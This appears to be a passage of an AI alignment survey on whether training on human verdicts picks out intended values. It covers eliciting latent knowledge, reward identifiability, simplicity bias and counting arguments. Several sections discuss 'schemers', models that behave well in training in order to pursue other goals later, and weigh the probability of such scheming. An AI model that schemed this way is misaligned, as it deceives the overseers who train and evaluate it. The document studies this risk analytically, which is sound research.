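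The report uses worst-case reasoning, rejecting a strategy as soon as it finds one plausible situation in which the strategy fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that the strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but not whether ordinary training produces human simulators, or how often. The report was hopeful, and expected either significant progress or a clear sense of the difficulty by the end of 2022.

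The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later reviewed proposed strategies in the same way. One was to penalize reporters that developers can easily adapt to many predictors, on the theory that a human simulator needs little more than the predicted video and so would work with almost any predictor. The Center replied that training could produce a scrambled human simulator that works only with its own predictor. This simulator would escape the penalty and still be simpler than direct translation.

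More practical work has tried to do without human answers. One method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. Another looks for directions in the model's internal activity that separate a statement from its contradiction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that such methods, and training on easy tasks, have performed well on a variety of datasets, but that it is unclear whether they would do as well on real tasks beyond human ability. They built test datasets around three of the difficulties such tasks may pose. Consistency may not distinguish the truth from what a well-informed rater would believe, since the two can be about equally consistent.

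*Activation Oracles* describes language models that answer ordinary questions about the internal activity of another model. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle helped uncover the word. This is progress on latent knowledge, but the researchers had chosen the task and could compare the oracle's answer with the secret word. No such comparison is possible for the grid plan.

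### Splitting behavior into aims and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that even a complete record of people's behavior is not enough to work out which of their choices were mistakes and what they really wanted. Trainers who don't want to take raters' verdicts at face value would therefore need more than behavior to identify the mistaken ones.

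They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) fits the person's actual behavior π when p(R) = π.

Every reward function R fits the person's policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. So π alone gives an AI no information about the person's aims. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, its *regret* (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits π.

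This is another no-free-lunch result, and the usual answer to those is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the preference doesn't help much here. Consider a rater who has approved the grid plan, and four ways to explain the rater's behavior:

| Planner | Reward function | Why the rater approved the grid plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the rater in fact does, 0 for anything else | The rater wanted exactly that |
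| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the rater in fact does, 0 for anything else | The rater hated doing it, and always does what they hate |
| Produces the rater's behavior whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The rater wanted nothing |
| Fairly sensible, but trusts a persuasive summary | How well off people are | The rater made a mistake |

The first three are degenerate. No reasonable person would offer them as explanations, but they are very simple once one has π. Measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K. Any pair that fits yields π when one applies the planner to the reward function, so a program for the pair is also nearly a program for π:

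K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

where c is a small constant. Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines beyond a description of π, so its length is at most K(π) + c. All three are therefore within a small distance of the shortest description that any pair could have.

Adding a minus sign to both the true reward function and the planner leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, because the two signs cancel. The resulting pair is about as simple as the true pair, but in it the person wants the opposite of everything they really want.

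These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because an accurate account of a person's biases contains many particular numbers. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of behavior doesn't settle which ones are.

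The proof assumes the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't resolve the ambiguity. It applies to raters who compare model outputs, because choosing between two answers is a kind of behavior. The usual reward model avoids the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that raters choose according to the logistic formula, with mistakes that become more likely as the two scores get closer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, because it specifies what counts as a mistake and doesn't come from the observations. People must share some assumptions of this kind, or they couldn't work out what one another want as well as they do. But the logistic formula is a poor assumption for the grid plan, because it doesn't allow for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so training puts that mistake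 into the reward.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Once the formula is in place, comparisons are surprisingly informative. If P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

If a rater prefers A 88% of the time, A's score is about two points higher than the alternative's. With enough repeated comparisons of every pair, a learner could recover the differences between all the scores. It couldn't detect a constant added to every score, but such a constant wouldn't affect any choice.

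Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for tasks with many steps, where each step earns a reward and later rewards are discounted to count for less. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data of a given kind narrow it only to a set of possible functions. Under the logistic formula, comparisons between all possible stretches of behavior fix the reward for every step that can occur. Comparisons between complete courses of action leave a little more open, because adding reward at one step and subtracting it later, adjusted for the discount, doesn't change how the courses compare. These comparisons also don't constrain the reward for any step that the system can't reach.

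Raters who never make mistakes would reveal less than raters who sometimes do. If they always choose A over B and B over C, a learner can infer the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. Scores of 10, 4 and 0 for A, B and C produce the same choices as scores of 10, 6 and 0. But an even gamble between A and C is worth 5 on average, so it is better than B under the first set of scores and worse under the second.

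Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerable if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application. Giving reward in advance meets this condition because the best course of action stays the same, but V1 and V2 don't, because they lead to different plans.

The theorems about comparisons apply directly to raters who compare model outputs, under two strong assumptions: the data are unlimited, and each choice depends on the true value of the outputs through exactly the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues say such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly. The second fails completely for the grid plan, because raters choose by apparent benefit. Unlimited comparisons would then identify apparent benefit very precisely. If trainers leave out the comparisons that raters can't judge, the data don't constrain the scores of the omitted plans.

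The same paper considers learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. When the two contain very different situations, what the system learns about the new one depends mostly on its inductive bias. A further theorem shows that even when the differences are small, the data may be consistent with any expected reward where the effects of actions have changed. This theorem applies to expert demonstrations and other data that can be computed from the long-run value of each action, but not to comparisons between outputs.

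### Low error and high regret

A reward model can make very few errors on new examples and still lead a system to choose a harmful plan. Suppose one output in a million is a polished but harmful plan with a true value of −10, which the reward model scores at +10. Every other score is right, and the best plan available has a true value of +9. The average error is 20 divided by a million, or 0.00002, but a system that searches for the highest score will choose the harmful plan. The system's regret, the value it loses by not choosing the best plan, is 19.

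Some algebra shows how low the error would have to be. Let ε be the average error, and let p be the probability of the rarest output in the training data. The errors on the best output and on the chosen one add up to at most ε/p, and so

regret ≤ ε / p

This is reassuring when there are few possible outputs and all of them are common. If an output involves just twenty yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 possible outputs, so p is below one in a million and ε must be below a millionth of whatever regret the developer can accept. Long texts have vastly more possibilities. It helps to limit how far the trained system can drift. If it can make no output more than M times as likely as it was in training, its average error is at most Mε. However, this limit also rules out outputs much better than those in the training data.

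The bound assumes that ε measures distance from true value. Developers who train on comparisons measure agreement with raters instead, so even perfect agreement limits only regret as measured by the raters' standard.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied a related failure in learning from preferences. Earlier work had mostly judged a learned reward by how well the system trained alongside it performed. McKinney and colleagues showed that a reward can pass this test and still fail to train a new system from scratch, which suggests that it never captured the intended behavior.

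### Modeling what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Raters who praised the robot hand thought it was holding the ball, so their praise is good evidence that they value holding the ball. Lang and Forré build a theory on this idea.

They describe an outcome by its *features*, the things about it that a person cares about. The person gives each feature a weight, and the value of an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. A rater's score uses the same weights but applies them to the features that the rater *believes* are there. In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories, and someone else wants to write stories that she will enjoy:

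| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only solution to the four equations in four unknown weights is −2, 2, 1 and −1. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories, dislikes moral lessons, and especially dislikes rule-breaking.

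Suppose a programmer scores blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If the programmer notices no holes in the other blocks either, the weight for security holes doesn't appear in any equation. A value function that gives +100 for a security hole then fits the scores as well as the true one.

A learner can recover the true penalty for a hole if it also sees a block whose hole the programmer noticed, and if it knows what the programmer believed about each block. Suppose the true weights are −10 for a hole and +3 for valid code. The block with the noticed hole scores −7, and an otherwise identical block with a missed hole scores +3. A learner that assumes the programmer saw both holes fits the scores best with a penalty of −5, half the true size. A learner that knows the programmer missed the second hole treats the +3 as a score for code without a hole, and recovers −10.

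Lang and Forré prove when this works in general. The ambiguity disappears exactly when every change to the weights that leaves all the raters' scores the same also leaves the value of every possible outcome the same. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features that raters believed they saw. Raters can therefore misjudge many cases, as long as their beliefs about the rated cases vary in enough ways.

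The main theorem assumes that raters give numerical scores. Lang and Forré treat choices between outputs in an appendix, under additional conditions. Comparisons can reveal less than scores. If Alice only compared the stories, and the logistic formula held, a learner would know the gaps between her scores but not the scores. Weights of 1, 5, 4 and −7 produce the same gaps, and they would make Alice a child who likes rule-breaking. Adding a fifth story with none of the four features would let the learner work out the scores from the gaps.

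Raters also have beliefs about the AI. A rater who expects a system to fail at a difficult method may prefer that it use an easy one, even if it could carry out the difficult one well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that such mistaken beliefs can lead training to a worse policy. This result concerns preferences, though the main theorem assumes that raters apply their preferences without error and that the system learns about each situation separately. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about the system changed their preferences.

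The hardest assumption to meet in Lang and Forré's theory is that someone knows both what the raters believed and which features the outcomes really have. For the grid plan, the relevant feature is real benefit. Raters' scores on simpler plans show that they value real benefit, which favors V1 over V2 as an account of what they want. But to score the grid plan with V1, a system must still determine that the plan's benefit is −5 and not +8, and no rater can supply that number.

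Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from large AI models, which may already represent them. In their theory, a linear translation from the model's features to the human ones is enough, provided it also reproduces what raters believe about the cases they see, so the model doesn't need an exact copy of people's concepts. Finding that translation for real benefit resembles the vault problem, where developers had to distinguish a reporter that reads off the diamond's location from one that predicts what people would conclude.

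## Whether a preference for simplicity picks the intended values

When several value functions fit every checked verdict, an obvious choice is the simplest. Scientists routinely choose between hypotheses this way, using Occam's razor. Simplicity seems to give the right result for emeralds, because "all emeralds are green" is shorter in English than any statement of the grue hypothesis. It also seems to count against V3, which needs an extra clause about whether a rater can follow the plan. It less clearly counts against V2, which has no such clause.

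### Description length and the choice of language

The standard measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which Goldblum and colleagues used to measure the pattern in a list of labels. Take a programming language U that can express any computation. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, defines the complexity of a string x in that language as

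K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here p is any program that makes U print x, and its length is in bits. The program for a value function takes a description of a case and prints a score. A learner can weight each hypothesis by 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a rival ten bits longer than V gets 1/1,024 of V's weight.

The subscript U matters because the length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in. In a language whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", the grue hypothesis is shorter, so Occam's razor favors it. Hutter thinks that Solomonoff's theory of induction, which uses these weights, can overcome the grue problem. But he also says that identifying which universal languages are "natural" is the field's most important open problem, and probably its hardest.

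The usual defense of description length is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages U and W there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for W written in U, which is a program in U that runs programs written in W. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest W program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_W(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

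However, c can be larger than the difference we care about. Suppose V1 takes 5,000 bits in U and V2 takes 5,300, and each language needs a 1,000-bit interpreter for the other. In W, V1 could then take as many as 6,000 bits and V2 as few as 4,300. So V1 is 300 bits shorter than V2 in U, but could be up to 1,700 bits longer in W. The theorem guarantees that the two languages rank a pair of value functions the same way only if their lengths differ by more than 2c bits in one of the languages.

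V and R can't differ much in length in any one language. Each is the other with a clause added, so the difference is at most the length of that clause, including the test for checkability. The constant for switching languages has no such limit. *Solomonoff induction* points out that the complexity of a given string can differ by any amount between two languages, since someone can always design a language with a one-symbol command for that string.

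The same review explains that every learner that works with probabilities has some simplicity bias, because it treats a hypothesis with probability P as if it had a description of −log₂ P bits. If a learner gives R a probability of 1/2 and V a probability of 1/1,024, there is a code in which R takes one bit and V takes ten. Saying that a learner prefers simple hypotheses is therefore uninformative unless one also says which code defines "simple".

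Computational complexity theory offers a partial answer. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once, with a fixed amount of work, and then reuse the definition. As learning problems get larger, this work becomes a smaller share of the total, so the choice of basic words matters less, provided that both languages can express the same things. Similarly, a sensible programmer whose language had no multiplication but had a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy would use that function once to define multiplication and then use multiplication instead. On this view, grue fits the world poorly because of a fact about the world, which analyzing words cannot reveal.

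This is a good reason not to worry much about vocabulary when a system has a lot to learn. It helps less with values, because the choice there is between two particular functions, V1 and V2. A fixed difference of a few hundred bits can determine that choice, no matter how much else the system has learned.

For emeralds, a badly chosen language also does limited harm, because later evidence corrects it. A predictor can average the predictions of all its hypotheses by weight and update the weights as results come in. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the predictor's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ w bits. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, however long the predictions go on. A gemologist who began with a strong preference for grue would make some bad predictions after *t* and then expect green emeralds. *Solomonoff induction* attributes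 this guarantee to every candidate having some positive weight, and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

Values lack this protection, because further checked verdicts leave the ratio of V1's weight to V2's exactly where the choice of language put it.

### The simplicity bias of neural networks

A neural network has a definite inductive bias, so researchers can measure what it favors instead of arguing about which language is natural. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias using Boolean functions of seven inputs, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every one of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers randomly set the parameters of a network with ten layers of 40 neurons 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated a function's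 complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one, with a probability that fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The two effects nearly cancel, so the random network was about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another.

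Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the random parameters from a wider distribution, which makes this type of network behave chaotically. Even in the most chaotic version they tested, each of the simplest functions was about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there are so many complex functions that the network still computed one nearly every time. The study's 2023 preprint includes a proof that all functions become equally likely in the fully chaotic limit, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

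The next step was to train both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, starting from 1,000 random settings, and then test them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training labels, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

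The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target. It got every training label right, so all its mistakes were on inputs outside the training set. If the intended value function is complicated, a network could similarly learn a simpler, wrong function that fits every checked verdict.

The experiment can't show whether V1 or V2 is simpler for a large language model. It measured how well a list of 128 bits compresses, and nobody has a comparable measurement for value functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in larger networks that classified images, and suggested a link with Solomonoff's universal theory. *Solomonoff induction* calls the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that it is a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity.

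Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for data that the simplicity bias does not suit. They varied the *activation function*, the formula that each neuron applies to its total input. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had found that ReLU causes much of the simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the activation function that gave the best generalization on each of more than 20 datasets.

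The search found almost nothing better than ReLU and its close relatives for classifying images. It found clear improvements for predicting numerical values, tables of data and arithmetic puzzles, and the better networks had learned more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tables, the new activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, an older method that handles abrupt changes well. Teney and colleagues suggest that people arrived at ReLU by trial and error, largely on image tasks, which would explain why it suits images so well.

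One of their tests closely resembles the choice between V1 and V2. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of an object. Either half was enough to predict the label, so the labels favored neither. In the test images, only one half was informative. A network with ReLU relied entirely on the digits, which are simpler. When only the photograph was informative, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

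A different activation function could steer the network toward the photographs, though with enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. So a developer can change which of two equally good patterns a network learns. But to find that activation function, the researchers used extra images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The equivalent for values would be correct verdicts on cases where real and apparent benefit differ, which raters can't supply for plans like the grid plan.

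### Counting arguments

In the example with twenty uncheckable cases, 1,048,576 value functions fit the checked verdicts, and only one is the intended function. One could argue from this count that training will almost certainly produce one of the others. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a similar argument about *schemers*, models that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two versions of it.

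In the strict version, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now is a good strategy for achieving it. More schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. In the hazy version, which doesn't compare totals, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing, but admits that it isn't especially principled.

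Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new cases, whereas one that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on them. There are more networks that memorize, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one of those.

They illustrate this with addition of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828 functions assign one of these sums to each pair. They cite an experiment that trained a network on 992 of these problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions answer all 992 correctly, and the share of them that gets more than half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen. Wider networks usually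 generalize better, although we would expect larger networks to generalize worse based on the count, since they can represent more functions.

Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Researchers have tested this by "poisoning" networks, which means adding a term to the training objective that rewards mistakes on held-out examples. In one case, the poisoned networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. A normally trained network reached 98.5% on new examples, and its parameters were quite close to those of the poisoned networks.

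Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle gives contradictory results when the same outcomes are divided up differently. In the extreme case, dividing them into only "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" gives every event a 50% chance. They reject the principle and put the chance that future AI systems spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

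The parody is a good reply to anyone who argues only by counting functions, since trained networks don't weight all functions equally. But nearly all the functions that fit the 992 sums are arbitrary outside them, like the coin-toss rivals to V, so the result doesn't help us choose between V1 and V2.

Several commenters on the essay defended a corrected count, of programs instead of functions. Suppose a program is a string of 100 bits. A rule that needs only 60 of them leaves 40 free, so 2^40 programs implement it. Only 2^30 programs implement a rule that needs 70 bits, so programs for the shorter rule outnumber those for the longer one by 1,024 to one. Counting programs is therefore equivalent to preferring simple rules, and it does not predict that networks memorize. Another commenter objected that the result now comes entirely from the weighting and not from the counting. If a coin comes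 up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, anyone can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

Carlsmith agreed that the hazy argument would have led people to give significant weight to memorization before anyone had trained a network. He didn't think this discredits the argument, and gave an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that last week Bob could have gone to any of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have misled us about what he did last week, but it's not clear that this should change our guess about the restaurant by much.

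Carlsmith argued that turning the addition result into evidence against scheming requires a property that training favors and schemers lack. He noted that simplicity is the most obvious candidate, but that it may favor schemers. He also agreed that direct evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh any count, just as we'd stop counting restaurants if we knew that Bob loved Mexican food.

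Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with something. If they are right, this tendency also counts against V3 and R, at least where a slight difference between two plans decides whether people can follow them. V2 has no such sudden change.

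A May 2026 version of the objection uses Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns how likely a randomly drawn chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
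- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the word "random" does not determine which to use. Counting value functions has the same problem. The intended function is one of 1,048,576 if we count every labeling of the twenty uncheckable cases, and one of three if we count only V1, V2 and V3.

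One commenter replied that the same problem recurs one level up. There may be many ways to spread probability over possible minds, the commenter argued, but almost all of them give a tiny share to minds that care about people. The post's author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter also pointed out that AI training, unlike the chord puzzle, is a real process, so there is a fact about which outcomes it makes likely, even if nobody knows it yet.

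The author agreed, and said people should therefore study the process. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that reliably produces good values. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said it should matter less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

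This seems right to me, and it leaves the count of rivals a modest role beside evidence about what training favors.

### Success on held-out cases

Developers usually test a model on *held-out* cases, which they kept out of its training data. Success on checkable held-out cases is limited evidence about uncheckable ones.

Suppose a model has learned V1, V2 or a lookup table that stores the training verdicts and guesses at random elsewhere, and we give each possibility a probability of 1/3. The model then gets 20 held-out verdicts right. V1 and V2 were certain to pass this test, while the lookup table had a chance of one in 1,048,576, so we should almost rule out the lookup table and give V1 and V2 a probability of about 1/2 each. The test has raised the probability of V1, which judges the grid plan correctly, but another million held-out plans of the same sort would leave it at about 1/2.

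Belrose and Pope mention broader evidence from John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on training data predicts performance on test data very well across many tasks, even when the test data look fairly different. This is a reason to expect a model not to fail just because a plan is somewhat longer or covers a new subject. But researchers can only run such tests where somebody knows the answer, so extending the finding to uncheckable cases is another inductive step of the kind Goodman questioned.

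Belrose and Pope would probably say that this worry takes goals too literally. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, natural selection favors both aims about equally. In their view, there need be no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and on this view such systems have the right aims in every sense that matters in practice.

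This is a reasonable answer for a frog that only ever meets flies. But V1 and V2 lead to different behavior, because a system with one would reject the grid plan and a system with the other would recommend it. If governments ask AI systems for plans that nobody can follow, the systems are likely to face choices like this one. In that case, even if we stop talking about inner goals, we still need to know which plan the system will recommend.

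A simple solution that passes its tests can be a warning sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a very simple system seems to solve one, and does well even on held-out data, it most likely relies on a superficial feature that will fail under slightly different conditions. The researchers therefore trained a small network to detect such shortcuts in a dataset. By the same reasoning, a very simple value function that reproduced every checked verdict about what is good for people would be suspect.

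### When the simpler function is the wrong one

Human values may be so complicated that a preference for simplicity selects against them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that following the intended values can require many particular rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a cruder, much simpler strategy can comply in most training cases. They support this with *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of learning that covers neural networks.

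The theory describes a *Bayesian* learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of a network's parameters and updates these probabilities on the data. Take a region of settings around one solution. After n examples, the region's probability depends on a quantity called its *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's average loss, or error, per example, and log is the natural logarithm. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how complex the solution is. It is low for a simple solution, where many nearby parameter settings work almost as well, and rises as more parameters have to be exactly right. The learner gives more probability to the region with the lower free energy.

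Misfit costs nL, which grows in proportion to the data, while complexity costs λ log n, which grows much more slowly. A simple but slightly wrong solution can therefore lead at first and lose later. Suppose that it has a loss 0.001 higher than an accurate but complex solution, and that its λ is lower by 10. It stays ahead as long as

n / log n < 10 / 0.001 = 10,000

and this holds until n is about 117,000:

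| Examples | Extra misfit cost of the simple solution | Extra complexity cost of the accurate solution | Favored solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | Accurate |

With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has an advantage of 82 units of free energy, or odds of about e^82 to one in its favor. So a learner with too few examples may settle on something simpler than the intended values, even when the data single those values out. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a finished model, as developers often do to run it on a phone or a robot, makes the problem worse because it tends to trade some accuracy for lower complexity.

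The situation is different for two value functions that fit equally well. Their losses are the same, so the misfit terms cancel, and the odds in favor of the simpler one are roughly

n^(Δλ)

where Δλ is the difference in complexity. With a difference of 10, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds by 2^10 = 1,024. There is no crossover, and more data only strengthen the preference for the simpler function. If V1 is the simpler of the two, this is good news, because ordinary checked verdicts will steadily favor it over V2. If V2 is simpler, each additional checked verdict makes V1 less likely, although every one of those verdicts agrees with V1.

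The crossover returns because raters make predictable mistakes and V2 can match some of them. Suppose V1 is simpler, with a λ lower by 10, and V2 has a loss lower by 0.001 because it predicts some of these mistakes. The numbers in the table then apply with V1 as the simple solution, so V1 leads until about 117,000 verdicts and V2 leads after that. With a larger dataset, a preference for simplicity would not pick the intended values unless developers also removed the predictable mistakes.

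Simplicity might also favor schemers. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that "the goal is" followed by whatever is in memory is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". A model capable of scheming would behave well in training under either goal. The simplest possible goal would presumably be something nobody wants, such as making everything black.

There are good replies to this. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes extra computation, and description length ignores running time. Carlsmith also considers arguments from simplicity weak, because he expects this extra computation to matter more than the benefit of a simpler goal. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous and offer another parody, in which a network that memorizes is simple because it can give the same answer to everything outside its training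 data. Carlsmith doubts that such a network is simple, since it would have to fit all the training data and then switch to a completely different function. The objections about extra computation and switching don't apply to V2, which needs neither.

Researchers dispute how well the free-energy formula describes actual training. Developers train networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters this method finds aren't necessarily the most probable ones for a Bayesian learner. The formula is also an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms.

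In one experiment, training did resemble the theory. Small networks built like language models learned a statistical task that they could solve with a general method or by memorizing the training problems. The general method was simpler, but memorizing gave a lower loss. The networks first approached the general method and later moved to memorizing, much as a Bayesian learner would as it received more data. In this case the simpler solution was also the one that generalized, so a stronger preference for simplicity would have helped.

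Mingard and colleagues also report that Bayesian calculations and gradient descent lead to roughly the same functions across many datasets and network types. Carlsmith notes, however, that arguing from counting or from simplicity means ignoring the path that training takes, and a network might settle on an early solution even if a simpler one exists. Mingard and colleagues think that much recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the network's original preference for simplicity.

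## Whether value words name categories a learner would find

Many philosophers have answered Goodman by arguing that green is a better category than grue, regardless of which is simpler. If "good for people" is likewise a better category than its rivals, a learner might settle on it for that reason.

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people project it or another predicate that covers the same things. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, Goodman's rule discards the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. People have projected "green" for thousands of years and have hardly ever projected "grue", so they should expect an emerald found in 2041 to be green.

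The rule also counts against V3, since nobody has a history of making predictions about plans that are "beneficial if a rater can follow them and harmful otherwise". It doesn't count against V2, because politicians, advertisers and publishers constantly predict what people will approve of, and did so long before anyone trained a reward model.

Scorzato finds several faults in entrenchment. It is unclear how to count past uses, such as whether a home experiment that someone can repeat thousands of times a day counts as much as one that physicists spent twenty years preparing. An old theory with a long list of patches would also have a better record than a new theory that is simple and accurate. This last fault matters for values because lawmakers in many countries spent centuries asking what was good for free men and ignoring the people those men enslaved. "Good for free men" therefore had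 a longer record of use there than "good for everyone".

### Natural kinds

Goodman's answer allows that "green" may have its record only through historical accident. W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that evolution helped produce that record, an argument the philosopher Cameron Buckner retells in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Some similarities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so people inherited a tendency to notice those similarities and not others, which is why green things look alike to us and grue things don't.

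In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine described a development away from this inherited sense, the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity", toward similarities that scientific hypotheses determine. Color, for example, helps animals choose food but matters little in most of physics.

Evolution presumably also gave people some sense of what harms them and their children, which would favor V1. But it may have given them a keen sense of what their neighbors approve of, since people who lose their neighbors' approval can also lose their help, and that would favor V2. Our ancestors never had to evaluate anything like 40,000 pages of control software, so there was no selection for judging such things correctly.

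Alternatively, the categories may exist in the world whether or not anyone notices them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans, and gives the chemical elements as the standard example. What is good for people depends on people in one sense, but they may not get to decide it, just as they don't decide what gives them scurvy.

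The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. For example, the members of a biological species resemble each other in this way, though no single trait is essential and there are borderline cases. In a 1988 essay, Boyd proposed that moral goodness is also such a cluster. Health, friendship, freedom and similar goods meet human needs, and under the right conditions they support one another.

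If Boyd is right, a learner that saw enough plans might well discover the cluster. But the features that win approval also form a cluster. Clear summaries, confident forecasts and respected names tend to appear together, because people who want approval learn to supply all of them.

### Regions in a conceptual space

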